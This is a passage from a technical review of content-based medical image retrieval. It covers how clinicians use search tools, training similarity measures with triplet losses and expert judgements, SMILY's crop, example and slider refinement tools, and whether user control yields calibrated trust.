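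In the lung CT study by Böttcher and colleagues, when search was optional, the two residents used it in 18 of 28 readings in the first session and 15 in the second. One resident went from 12 searches to eight and the other from six to seven. The resident who cut back had found the searches slightly less relevant overall, and the researchers suggest that this was the reason. But the second session repeated the scans from the first, so both residents had less need to search, and changes this small could easily be due to chance.

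Elsewhere, clinicians used retrieval readily. The Charité radiologists opened the search tool in 132 of the 144 readings in which they had it. They consulted Radiopaedia in 18% of those readings, compared with 60% of readings without the tool, and Google in 10%, compared with 38%. In the study by Röhrich and colleagues, radiologists with access to the tool used it every time they looked something up, and in 70% of those searches they used nothing else.

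These numbers probably overstate everyday use. Each Charité radiologist had the tool for only four cases, right after a tutorial and with an experimenter in the room. None of these studies followed clinicians through the months of ordinary work needed to find out whether they stop using a tool.

The time a clinician would otherwise spend may matter as much as the quality of the search results. A dermatologist who can judge a mole in under six seconds has little reason to compare it with 28 others. A radiologist who would otherwise spend several minutes on reference sites has a much better reason to try an image search, even one that often returns a poor match. Retrieval also adds less time with practice. In the Haubold study, it lengthened readings by 34% in the first half of the cases and by only 7% in the second, according to Böttcher and colleagues.

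Clinicians may also give up on retrieval within a single case. The residents in Böttcher's study could have run another search on the same scan, but they never did, not even on a different region when the first list of results was poor. Some of the SMILY pathologists did search again.

### What separates helpful retrieval from the rest

Retrieval seems to help in two ways, and a buyer should test them separately. One is that the labels on the retrieved cases together suggest a diagnosis. This probably explains much of the Zurich result, because seven of the nine participants would have scored higher if they had copied the most common label. A classifier could give the same suggestion much faster. Of the studies in the table, only Vienna's compared the two, and the classifier did better, although the layout suited retrieval badly. A fair comparison would show one group the six nearest images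 and another the network's probabilities.

The other benefit is quick access to reference cases that a clinician can reason about. This fits the orbital study, where the radiologists were mostly unfamiliar with the diseases and used the tool in place of other references. This benefit depends more on the clinician's skill, since the labels can disagree and the clinician has to decide which resemblance matters. The lung expert who found mismatched results relevant may have been making that judgment. If so, a resident and an expert could get very different value from the same list, and a trial with residents alone would miss the difference.

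It is less clear which cases benefit most. The pathologists improved far more on the difficult liver grades than on the lymph nodes, where they were already accurate. In the orbital study, the gain was largest for cases the radiologists called easy. But they rated the difficulty after the reading, so a good match might have made a hard case seem easy.

These studies give little evidence about trust. The table draws on the full paper for six of them. Those six recorded accuracy, time, use, relevance or confidence in the diagnosis, but none reported a direct rating of trust in the search tool. Confidence in a diagnosis is different from trust in the tool, because a radiologist can be surer of a diagnosis when the search results were obviously wrong and easy to rule out.

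In Zurich, clinicians' confidence became a better guide to whether their diagnoses were correct. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct diagnoses but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones. The pathology results are less reassuring. Average confidence rose for all four pathologists on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%, a difference of one slide.

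## Training the similarity measure on expert knowledge

Most of the mismatches that clinicians have to sort through come from the similarity measure, so the most direct remedy is to retrain it. In the two-coordinate example, lowering the weight on stain ranked the right case first. Real embeddings have no single coordinate for stain, but developers can make a comparable adjustment by training the network on examples of what should count as similar.

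### The triplet loss

The usual training example is a triplet: an anchor image, a positive that should lie close to it, and a negative that should lie further away. The triplet loss is a penalty for getting the order wrong:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

The loss is zero once the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin. Until then, each training step adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

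In the two-coordinate example, let the query be the anchor. Case A (same grade, different laboratory) is the positive, at a distance of 0.8, and case B (different grade, same laboratory) is the negative, at 0.5. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is max(0, 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.5. Suppose training can change only w, the weight on stain differences, and lowers it by 0.2 at each step.

| Step | w | Distance to A | Distance to B | Loss |
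| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |

Case A overtakes case B at the second step, but training continues until the margin is satisfied, which leaves some room for error on new images.

The outcome depends on which case the developer labels as the positive. If the training set had paired images by laboratory, case B would be the positive, the loss would start at max(0, 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.2) = 0, and the network would keep its bias towards stain. A positive with the right grade can also leave this bias in place. If it comes from the query's own laboratory and matches the query in both coordinates, its distance is 0, the loss is max(0, 0 − 0.5 + 0.2) = 0, and the network learns nothing about stain from the triplet. To remove the laboratory's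 influence, a developer has to take positives from other laboratories and negatives from the query's own, which is how MOSAIC builds its test questions.

### Diagnosis labels

The diagnosis is the easiest form of expert knowledge to obtain. Two images with the same label can form a positive pair, or the network can learn to predict the label and produce embeddings as a by-product. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested the second approach. They trained seven networks to recognise 13 findings on chest X-rays and compared the networks' choices with a radiologist's in the same triplet test used for the public models.

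The label-trained networks chose the same candidate as the radiologist in 44–52% of 276 triplets, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better on the 70 triplets in which only one candidate shared a finding with the reference (43–53%), although labels should help most there. The task was feasible, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 triplets. The networks were also reasonably good at recognising findings, and the smaller networks had an average AUC of about 0.80.

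Label training also made the result lists unstable. Two label-trained chest networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, shared just 6–10% of an image's nearest neighbours, while pairs trained by other methods shared 41–80%. The effect was weaker for tissue images, where label-trained pairs shared 27–36%. This instability probably arises because a classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary, and many arrangements of the images within a diagnosis do that equally well. A hospital that installs a retrained version of such a system could find that almost every list has changed, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest first comparing the old and new versions' neighbours on unlabelled images.

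*Meta-Entity Driven Triplet Mining for Aligning Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) chooses triplets according to descriptions of the abnormality as well as the disease, to try to preserve differences between cases with the same diagnosis. It reports better chest X-ray retrieval than earlier methods.

### Maps of where a classifier looks

An older idea was to keep using labels that are easy to collect but focus the network on the diseased area. In *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to classify chest X-rays as showing or not showing one condition. They then computed a saliency map for each image and trained a second network on the maps alone. They ranked images by the distances between the second network's embeddings. Neither network's training used a triplet loss or any rankings.

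For the test, an experienced radiologist ranked ten past images by similarity to each of fifteen queries, ten for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and five for possible pneumonia. The map-based network matched these rankings more closely than the plain classifier did for both conditions, and its scores fell within the range of two other radiologists who ranked the same images. A rival network with a built-in attention mechanism did well on effusion but worse than the plain classifier on pneumonia.

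The score was nDCG, which rewards a ranking for placing the most similar images near the top and reaches 1 for a perfect order. The map-based network exceeded 0.88 on four of the five pneumonia queries, though a random order of the ten images would already average about 0.70. The test may also have favoured the maps slightly. Silva and colleagues chose their mapping method partly because its maps best matched what the main radiologist considered relevant, and they used the same radiologist's rankings as the correct answers.

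They also warn that the maps show only correlations. If a classifier relies on a trace left by the scanner, the map will highlight that trace. The 2023 Zurich skin study also used such maps, but several larger projects since 2025 have taken their positive examples from text.

### Radiology reports and case reports

A radiology report records what an expert noticed in an image, and hospitals already hold millions of them. In *RadIR*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that two images are alike if their reports are alike. Their software splits each report into findings for 90 anatomical structures and scores how closely patients' findings match for each structure. They then use a triplet loss to train a network to reproduce the order of those scores. The user can name a structure, such as the heart, and get images ranked by their similarity in that structure alone.

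When searches named a structure, an average of 20.8% succeeded within the first three results on chest X-rays, compared with 14.4% for the best older model. On chest CT, the average was 55.2%, compared with 43.9%. The older models could not use the structure's name, which gave the new model an advantage. More importantly, the same report score was used to choose the training examples and to decide which results were correct. The gain is evidence that the network learned to imitate the reports, but no radiologist checked whether the images looked more alike.

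*QureRadEmbed* (2026) trained a model for comparing radiology reports on clinical attributes, with mixed results for how well report similarity follows expert judgement. Training raised the model's rank correlation with expert counts of clinically significant errors from 0.207 to 0.336, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A purpose-built report score reached 0.445. The same training lowered the correlation with human ratings of how similar two passages were, from 0.575 to 0.494 for paragraphs and from 0.428 to 0.246 for sentences.

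Shmueli and colleagues used their pairs from linked case reports for training as well as testing. For searches that combined an image with a short description, they used a triplet loss with a margin of 0.09. They included hard negatives, which are images that the untrained network rated as similar to the anchor but that came from unrelated reports, because easy negatives already have a loss of zero. For these searches, the average share of a query's listed matches that appeared in the top ten rose from 20.5% to 31.6%. For image-only searches, trained with a related loss, it rose from 14.6% to 20.2%. The radiologist who reviewed 17 searches saw results only from the retrained network, so the change in expert agreement is unknown.

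### Direct judgements of similarity

All these sources are substitutes for asking people which images are alike. The largest attempt to use people's own answers concerns photographs of everyday objects. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a paper in *Nature*, started from 4.7 million answers by 12,340 people, each of whom had looked at sets of three photographs and picked the odd one out. The team proceeded in three steps:

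1. They took a pretrained network and learned a transformation of its embeddings, x′ = Wx + b, that brought together the pairs people had grouped. W is a full-scale version of the single weight w, since it can reweight and mix all the coordinates. A penalty kept W close to uniform scaling, to preserve what the network already knew about near neighbours.
2. This "teacher" judged 10 million new triplets. It gave a probability for each possible answer, so that close calls stayed close.
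3. They retrained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

When the three photographs came from broadly different categories, the original networks picked the same odd one out as most people did in 36–57% of cases, and the retrained ones did so in 66–69%. Guessing would give 33%. Individual people matched each other 62% of the time, and a network can exceed that figure because it is scored against the majority answer. For subtle differences within one category, most networks started at 46–58% and the retrained ones reached 59–63%, just below the human level of 66%. Pathologists make this subtler kind of comparison, where the improvement was smaller, when they separate neighbouring Gleason grades.

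The retrained networks also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. For the broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A retrieval system with this property could warn the user when its ranking was uncertain.

Experts should judge the similarity of medical images, because training changes which images look alike to people. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) had students rate the similarity of pairs of skin lesions before and after 500 practice trials on ten diagnoses. The practice changed how similar the lesions appeared to the 31 students in the final sample. A network trained on the general public's ratings would therefore learn a beginner's idea of similarity.

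Studies that train similarity measures on expert judgments have stayed small. Muramatsu's 2003 network learned from radiologists' ratings of breast masses. Twenty years later, *Image Perceptual Similarity Metrics for the Assessment of Basal Cell Carcinoma* fitted models to experts' scores for colour and texture, using 80 training samples.

The closest recent equivalent is *Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (Kabus, Hindel and colleagues, 2026), which used 53 photographs of wounds from 21 patients with a rare blistering disease. For each of 513 triplets, a dermatologist decided which of two wounds looked more like a third. These judgements were too few to train on, so the team kept them for testing.

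The researchers adapted an existing skin-image network by training it to match altered copies of the same wound image. They also gave a language model a dermatologist's written descriptions of the wounds and asked it the same kind of question almost 69,000 times. They then used a triplet loss with a margin of zero to turn its answers into an embedding. Agreement with the dermatologist rose from 67.9% for the best unadapted network to 71.6% for the adapted one, and to 73.5% with the descriptions added.

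With 513 triplets, each percentage is uncertain by about four points either way, and probably more because the triplets reuse the same 53 photographs. Kabus and colleagues also seem to have chosen some details, such as how much weight to give the images, after seeing results on the same triplets, which would inflate the final figure.

For none of the medical sources is there a large test of expert agreement before and after training:

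| Source of similarity | Judges | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis labels (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 1 radiologist | 43–51% (public models) | 44–52% |
| Saliency maps (Silva and colleagues) | 1 radiologist, 15 queries | Plain classifier | Closer to the radiologist's ranking |
| Radiology reports (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) | None | – | – |
| Linked case reports (Shmueli and colleagues) | 1 radiologist, 17 searches | Not judged | Right diagnosis in the top five for 12 of 17 |
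| Altered copies and wound descriptions (Kabus and colleagues) | 1 dermatologist | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| Human judgements, broad everyday categories (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | General public | 36–57% | 66–69% |

### The limits of a fixed measure

Expert judgements take a long time to collect. At ten seconds per triplet, a radiologist could judge 1,000 triplets in about three hours, but 4.7 million would take 13,000 hours. The teacher method of Muttenthaler and colleagues reduces the number of human judgements needed, since it can generate many artificial answers from a modest set of human ones. It is unknown how few expert answers would be enough for a teacher model in medicine.

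The radiologists who judged the chest X-rays and the lung CT results often disagreed, so collecting more answers would not settle whose judgement the network should learn. Training on probabilities, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, at least prevents the network from learning a divided judgement as a certain one. Experts may also agree more on narrower questions. Their scores were highly consistent in the basal cell carcinoma study, which asked about colour and texture separately.

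The hardest limit is the one that a SMILY pathologist described, a relevant feature that changes within a single case. Suppose that one past case shares the query's glands and another shares its inflammation. A pathologist who is studying the glands wants the first case on top, and a few minutes later, when the inflammation matters, wants the second. If both preferences enter the training set, the two triplets have the same anchor but opposite positives. Let x be the difference between the two distances and m the margin. The combined loss is

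max(0, x + m) + max(0, −x + m)

which is never less than 2m, whatever the network does. With a margin of 0.2, a loss of at least 0.4 always remains, and the network can do no better than place the two cases at roughly equal distances, which suits neither purpose. More data or a larger network would not help, because the distance formula has no input for what the pathologist wants to know. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks ignore context. *RadIR* supplies some of it by letting the user name a structure, but only from the 90 that its developers chose, and a structure's name does not distinguish glands from inflammation in the same piece of tissue.

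Retraining is still useful because a better default leaves the user with less to correct. In image-only searches, Shmueli and colleagues' training improved the median rank of the first listed match from 65 to 37. At 15 images a page, as in SMILY, the match would move from the fifth page to the third. Tools that ask users to pick good results as examples also need a starting list that contains some.

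The same experiment allows a rough comparison of retraining with information from the user. Retraining the network raised the share of listed matches in the top ten by about six percentage points. Adding a short description of the finding raised it by about the same amount, and doing both raised it by 17 points. The descriptions came from the dataset's own notes on what the matching images had in common, so they were probably better than what a busy clinician would type.

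## Letting the user adjust similarity during a search

A pathologist who switches from comparing glands to comparing inflammation needs a new ranking within seconds, and retraining the network takes too long. Refinement tools change the search without changing the network or its stored embeddings. Most move the query to another point in the embedding space, and a few change how the software measures distance.

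### Relevance feedback

The oldest method is relevance feedback, which came to image search from text search. The user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the software searches again. According to *An Improved Relevance Feedback in CBIR* (2020), the software can use the marks to refine the query, adjust the similarity measure, or both. In the two-coordinate example, a pathologist might mark case A (same grade, another laboratory) as relevant and case B (another grade, same laboratory) as irrelevant. The software could then move the query towards A and away from B. It could also lower the weight on stain, because A differs from the query in stain and B does not.

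*Content-based histopathology image retrieval using CometCloud* describes a test on images of blood cells and kidney tissue. Two pathologists labelled the first 100 results of each search, and the software used their labels to move many of the correct ones up the list. Those 100 results already included every similar case in the datasets, so the feedback only had to improve their order. A clinician making a diagnosis is unlikely to label 100 images, and the pathologists who used SMILY picked only about two good results at a time.

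A mark also doesn't tell the software why a result is good. With two marked images and 128 coordinates, many explanations fit equally well.

### SMILY's three refinement tools

Cai and colleagues built three tools that let pathologists be more specific.

A pathologist can crop the image by drawing a box around a region, such as one gland. The software embeds the crop and searches with it in place of the whole image, so nothing outside the box affects the ranking. The network only accepts certain proportions. The version of SMILY in *Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (2019) took rectangles with sides of 200 to 400 pixels and resized them to a 224-pixel square, which would squash a long, narrow selection. In the version with refinement tools, the software finds the nearest acceptable crop and outlines it in red, so users can see what the network will receive. Cropping can remove a distracting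 gland but not a dark stain, because the stain is inside the box too.

When a pattern fills the whole image, the pathologist can refine the search by picking results that show it well. The software averages their embeddings and uses the average as the new query in place of the original image's embedding. Cai and colleagues chose this design because early users found the results easier to interpret when they stayed close to the chosen examples. But the search then loses any feature of the patient's tissue that the examples lack.

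**Moving a slider.** The pathologist asks for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands. If q is the query's embedding, V is the concept vector for that feature and s is the slider setting, the new query is

q′ = q + sV

A setting of +0.5 moves the query by half of V towards images with more fusion, and −0.5 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. The software then finds the stored images nearest to the moved query, q′. Unlike the other two tools, a slider lets the user ask for something that appears in neither the query nor the results.

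SMILY also had simpler aids. Users could limit the results to the diagnoses they wanted to compare, or split one diagnosis into visually distinct subgroups. A scatterplot coloured by diagnosis showed each result's distance from the query and updated after every adjustment.

### How the software learns a concept vector

The network never learned the term "fused glands", but images with fused glands may still lie towards one side of the embedding space. Cai and colleagues found the direction as follows:

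1. Pathologists listed the features that matter in diagnosing prostate cancer. The list also included artefacts of slide processing.
2. Two pathologists looked at 100 images and labelled which features each one contained.
3. For each feature, a linear classifier found the flat boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the feature from those of a random set without it.
4. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the images with the feature.

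A feature's vector can be learned from few labelled images. Vectors learned from 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to those learned from all the labels for the same feature, which means the two were about 26 degrees apart. A step of length 1 along the 20-label vector therefore moves 0.9 in the intended direction and 0.44 at right angles to it, and this sideways movement can change features that the user did not ask about. Because the comparison uses the full set of labels as its standard, it doesn't test whether the full set captures the feature correctly.

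The choice of negative examples matters as much as their number. When early users asked for less gland fusion, they expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands. The classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from random other images, and tissue without glands also counts as "not fused". Cai and colleagues fixed this by training *relative* concept vectors, using images of the opposite feature as negative examples, so that the slider runs from separate glands to fused ones.

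### The three cases again

In the two-coordinate example, the concept vectors are simply the two axes, so a slider changes one coordinate of the query.

| Search | Query point | Distance to A (right case) | Distance to B | Distance to C | First result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | B |
| Fusion raised by 0.5 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.40 | C |
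| Stain lowered by 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.03 | A |

The pathologist first sees case B, whose glands are less fused than the query's, and might reasonably ask for more fusion. Any increase above 0.2 pushes B down the list but brings up case C, which has too much fusion and the wrong diagnosis. The problem was the stain, and lowering it by more than about 0.24 puts the right case first.

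A slider only helps a user who has correctly identified what went wrong. That may be hard when the stain is the cause, since SMILY's users tended to look for explanations in the tissue.

The pathologist wants the software to ignore stain, but even the right slider, which lowers the stain coordinate, makes it look for paler images instead. Suppose the archive also holds a case D with exactly the query's gland fusion and a very dark stain of 1.7. Its distance is initially 0.8, the same as case A's, but lowering the stain coordinate by 0.5 increases it to 1.3, farther than any other case. If the software gave stain a weight of zero, A and D would both be at distance 0.

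*CLAY* (2026) describes a method closer to this kind of reweighting. The user states a condition in words, and the software adapts the space it uses to compare images to that condition. It needs no retraining and does not have to embed the database again. The method was developed for general images, such as photographs of people and objects, so its value for tissue images or scans is unknown.

### The blinded test of the tools

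Cai and colleagues tested whether each tool changed the results as intended. Pathologists saw results from before and after an adjustment side by side, without knowing which were which, and rated on a 7-point scale how strongly the requested feature was present.

For the crop tool, the team used ten images in which the important glandular structure filled about a quarter of the picture. One pathologist made the crops and two others rated the results. The other two tools shared a set of 40 query images, ten for each of four features: the amount of stroma (the supporting tissue around the glands), overstaining with the pink dye eosin, fused glands and tubular glands.

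| Tool | Query images | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Feature more present after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop | 10 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% of comparisons |
| Examples | 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Slider | 40 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

All three tools clearly worked in this sense, and the sliders were the most reliable. Most of the crop tool's other comparisons were ties, usually because the original results already showed plenty of the structure. With the example tool, 11% of comparisons were ties, and in 7% the new results showed less of the feature.

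The ratings cover only the requested feature, not whether the new results still resembled the patient's tissue in other respects or would help with a diagnosis. A program that returned any images with fused glands, regardless of the query, would have scored very well on the fused-gland searches. This limitation matters most for the example tool, which discards the query.

To check for side effects, a pathologist who had not been told the names of the features looked at the slider results and tried to work out what each slider controlled. The pathologist identified most of them without naming any other features. For the fused glands slider, however, the pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fusion in real tissue. Pathologists are less surprised by side effects of that kind, but the slider still changes more than the feature it is labeled with.

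### Speed and failures in use

The twelve pathologists in the later trial combined the tools, often cropping first to make a coarse change and then making finer changes with examples or sliders. Some moved the fused-gland slider back and forth and looked at the old diagnoses along the way, to see where a borderline case lay between Gleason grades 3 and 4.

A round took 86 seconds with examples and 15 with sliders. Users made more slider adjustments in a row, so the gap was smaller over a whole series of consecutive rounds, which took 139 seconds with examples and 91 with sliders. Cai and colleagues think the example tool was slow because users had to choose the images and then decide whether the new results were better, which was difficult when the change was subtle.

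The most common problem with examples was that they contained several features at once. An average keeps whatever the chosen images have in common, whether or not the user wants it. One pathologist saw no improvement and realised why: "I'm picking ones that have a lot of stroma." The query had a lot of stroma too, so the search stayed in the same part of the embedding space each round until the pathologist switched to a slider. Examples that differ from one another cause a different problem. If the pathologist in the two-coordinate example picks cases A and C, the new query lies at (1.05, 0.5), equally far from the right case and the wrong one.

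A slider can return images that only appear to show the chosen feature. At the highest setting, the fused-gland slider returned some images of benign stroma, whose small dots resemble extremely fused glands. These errors were rare but jarring, because the pathologist was looking for the opposite of benign tissue. Cai and colleagues suggest adding such look-alikes to the negative examples when training the vector.

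Users also adjusted the search too far. One moved a slider, said "It went a little too far" and moved it back. Another worried about reading too much of their own interpretation into the search, and wanted to change the appearance of the results while keeping the diagnosis the same. SMILY's diagnosis filter could do part of this, but the pathologist is still trying to establish the diagnosis, and fixing it in advance hides the evidence against it.

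These results suggest a rough guide:

| Situation | Tool to try | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One structure matters and its surroundings distract | Crop | Stain and scanner effects remain |
| A pattern fills the image and some results show it well | Examples | Other features that the examples share |
| No result shows the feature, or all the good ones share an unwanted one | Slider | Look-alikes at high settings |
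| The case lies between two grades | Slider, in small steps | Overshoot |
| Results match the query's colour better than its tissue | Stain slider, if there is one | It favours paler or darker images and does not ignore colour |
| The choice is between a few known diagnoses | Diagnosis filter | It hides diagnoses the user has not considered |

Users can adjust similarity only for concepts that someone has already prepared. Pathologists asked for more sliders, including one for the number of dividing cells. Each concept needs about 20 labels, so a hospital could add more with fairly little work. Before clinicians use a new slider, the hospital should check whether it also responds to features that look like the intended concept.

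### Mixed regions and sketches

Averaging embeddings can cause problems even within a single selected region. If half of the region is tumour and half is inflamed tissue, the average may match neither. Roesel and colleagues avoid this in their search engine for salivary gland tumours. The software cuts the region into patches and compares their embeddings. If the patches all have a cosine similarity above 0.8, it averages them into one query. Otherwise it groups similar patches and searches with one query per group, and a past case ranks higher if it matches every group. The pathologist can open any result to see which patches matched. However, the software groups patches by visual similarity, so a pathologist who cares only about the tumour still has to draw a tighter box.

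A sketch lets the user search without a suitable image. *Sketch-based Medical Image Retrieval* (Kobayashi, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for brain tumours on MRI and lung cancers on CT. The user picks a nearly normal template slice at the right location and draws the tumour on it. One network turns the template into an embedding of the normal anatomy, another turns the drawing into an embedding of the abnormality, and the software adds the two to make the query. This is similar to SMILY's q + sV, except that the second vector comes from the user's drawing. For brain tumours, the user can draw three components separately: the part that takes up contrast dye, the surrounding swelling, and the core that is dead or does not take up dye.

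Ten healthcare professionals, all co-authors of the paper, tried the system after five practice drawings. They copied the tumour in each test brain image, and for every image, on average, more than 60% of the first five results matched the tumour in size, location and contrast pattern. An ordinary search with the image itself reached 32%. The gap probably overstates the advantage of sketching, because the network behind the ordinary search had learned only to tell abnormal images from normal ones. That training did little to make it match a tumour's size or location, which a sketch specifies.

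The sketches were particularly good at finding isolated images, which are so unusual that they are not among the nearest neighbours of any other image. An ordinary search is unlikely to find them. At least seven of the ten testers found each of five such brain scans within the first five results. However, the testers were copying an image in front of them, which is easier than looking for a rare case that may not exist.

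The lung results show that a search can fail when the control does not let users specify the relevant feature. Users could draw only one kind of lung tumour tissue, so they could not distinguish solid tumour from the hazy areas that radiologists call ground-glass opacity. For one of the five lung images they copied, only one tester in nine found the original scan in the first five results.

### Asking in words

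The simplest text control lets the user search with a description instead of an image. In PathSearch, the pathology system that Wang and colleagues tested with four pathologists, text searches found cases with a given diagnosis almost as well as image searches did. On slides from several cancers, the first result had the right diagnosis in 88.8% of text searches and 91.4% of image searches. On prostate slides from another hospital, the figures were 81.2% and 83.9%. However, a description of a known cancer does not help a pathologist who wants cases like the tissue on the screen but with less inflammation.

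To let a user adjust a search with a text instruction, the software has to combine the instruction with the image. Many models embed images and text separately. In *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that searches that simply add the two embeddings often return the original image, because the match with the image outweighs the instruction. They adapted a multimodal language model to read the image and text together and produce one embedding. To test searches that combined an image with an instruction, they used sets of images from pathology books and had the model look for another image from the same set, so the test does not show how well the model finds similar patients.

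Searches handle exclusions especially poorly. A radiologist might want chest X-rays with "pleural effusion but no cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) reports that existing models essentially fail at this because they link the excluded term to images that show the finding, so the radiologist may get more enlarged hearts. SMILY also mishandled a negative request at first. Its initial results for "less fused glands" reduced the fusion but removed the glands as well. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system for medical education, gives users one field for an element to remove and another for an element to add, so they don't have to use the word "no".

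### Can clinicians choose the kind of similarity?

Some systems let clinicians choose the axis of similarity during a search. SMILY offered pathologists this choice in 2019, and research systems in radiology offer it too. In *RadIR*, for example, Zhang and colleagues let users name the anatomical structure to compare. In May 2026, Spada and colleagues wrongly wrote that no existing system offers this choice, citing *RadIR* as their source.

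Naming a structure helps more for some structures than for others. On chest CT, searches that named the pancreas found a match within the first three results 48.7% of the time, compared with 20.5% for an older model that could not use the name. For the heart, the figures were 34.2% and 33.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that older models already focus on the structures that reports mention most, so naming one of those adds little.

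A month after the review appeared, a team with several of the same members extended the idea in *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their system, MedReCo, covers X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, and lets users name one of 42 anatomical structures, 69 abnormal findings or 28 diseases. They tested it on six groups of easily confused findings, such as a kidney swollen with urine and a harmless cyst in the same place. Its first result was correct more often than the best older model's in all six groups, by an average of 8.6 percentage points. As with *RadIR*, the older models could not use the name the user gave, and no radiologist judged the results.

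A drawback of naming a finding rather than a structure is that the radiologist must already have decided what the scan shows. In one of the paper's examples, the older model returned cysts when asked for cases of a swollen kidney, which counted as an error. A radiologist who wanted to know what else the scan could show might have found the cysts more useful than another swollen kidney.

The claim is true of treatment response and urgency, which Spada and colleagues also had in mind. None of these systems can search for patients whose tumours shrank in a similar way. MedReCo's companion model can describe how a finding has changed between two scans, but it does not search for other patients with the same change. None of the systems offers urgency as an option either, although users can specify location with a sketch or the name of a structure.

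## Whether user control produces calibrated trust

The main evidence on user control in medical image retrieval is a trial in which twelve pathologists trusted SMILY more when they could adjust its search. Their trust would be calibrated only if they also trusted sound results more than misleading ones, which the trial did not measure. Experiments in neighbouring fields suggest that user control could improve clinicians' judgement but also give them false assurance.

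### The trial with twelve pathologists

Cai and colleagues recruited pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience after residency. Each completed a 30-minute online tutorial on two interfaces, spent an hour and a half diagnosing six prostate images, and then completed a questionnaire and an interview. One interface was SMILY with its refinement tools, and the other showed the most similar images in a ranked grid, as older medical retrieval systems do. The researchers called them "Version A" and "Version B" so the names would not bias participants.

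To make the task hard, the researchers chose images on which pathologists had already given conflicting diagnoses. Two lay on the border between cancer grades, two had an irrelevant feature larger than the relevant one, and two contained a mixture of patterns. Each pathologist diagnosed one image of each type with each interface, in random order. They rated their effort and the usefulness of the retrieved examples after every image, but rated their trust only at the end.

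The trust questions covered capability (whether the software seems competent) and benevolence (whether it seems to serve the user's interests). All ratings used a 7-point scale.

| Average rating | Ranked list | Refinement tools | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 4.7 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
| Benevolence | 2.6 | 5.8 | below 0.001 |
| Usefulness of the examples for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.025 |
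| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| Willingness to keep using the software | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.001 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.034 |

All twelve pathologists preferred the version with refinement tools, seven of them "totally". The trial detected no difference between the interfaces in frustration, diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7).

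### Why the ratings do not establish calibration

Some of the extra trust was probably deserved. Both interfaces searched with the same kind of embeddings, but the one that let users replace a bad list of results was more capable, and the blinded test confirmed that its tools returned results with more of the requested feature.

The 3.2-point rise in benevolence was more than twice the rise in capability and is harder to justify. Cai and colleagues suggest that the software may have seemed more benevolent because it adapted to users' interests. A search that responds to the controls can give the same impression even when it returns misleading cases.

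The single trust rating per interface is a bigger problem. A pathologist who believed SMILY's results on two images and rightly dismissed them on the third might give the software a 6 for capability, and so might one who believed the results on all three. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the results, so they could not check whether trust fell when the results got worse.

The comparison may also have lowered the ranked list's ratings, because everyone had learned about the refinement tools in the tutorial. While using the list, one pathologist complained, "I'm lamenting the fact that I can't do more refine-by-example".

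The accuracy result is weak evidence either way, because the twelve pathologists diagnosed only three images each per interface, for a total of 36 diagnoses with each. If about half were correct, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be roughly ±23 percentage points, so the tools could have raised or lowered accuracy by 20 points without the trial detecting it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

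The trial detected no rise in pathologists' confidence, which is mildly reassuring, because confidence should have risen if the tools had made them falsely sure of their diagnoses. However, the trial included so few diagnoses that it could have missed a modest rise.

### Evidence that control helps users find errors

The best argument for calibration is that some pathologists used the tools to test the search. When a result was unexpected, they removed the suspected cause and searched again. Over time, some began cropping out areas they had found troublesome before searching. Calibrated trust needs this kind of specific knowledge, because a user who knows that a large benign gland distorts the search can distrust the results for that image without rejecting the software.

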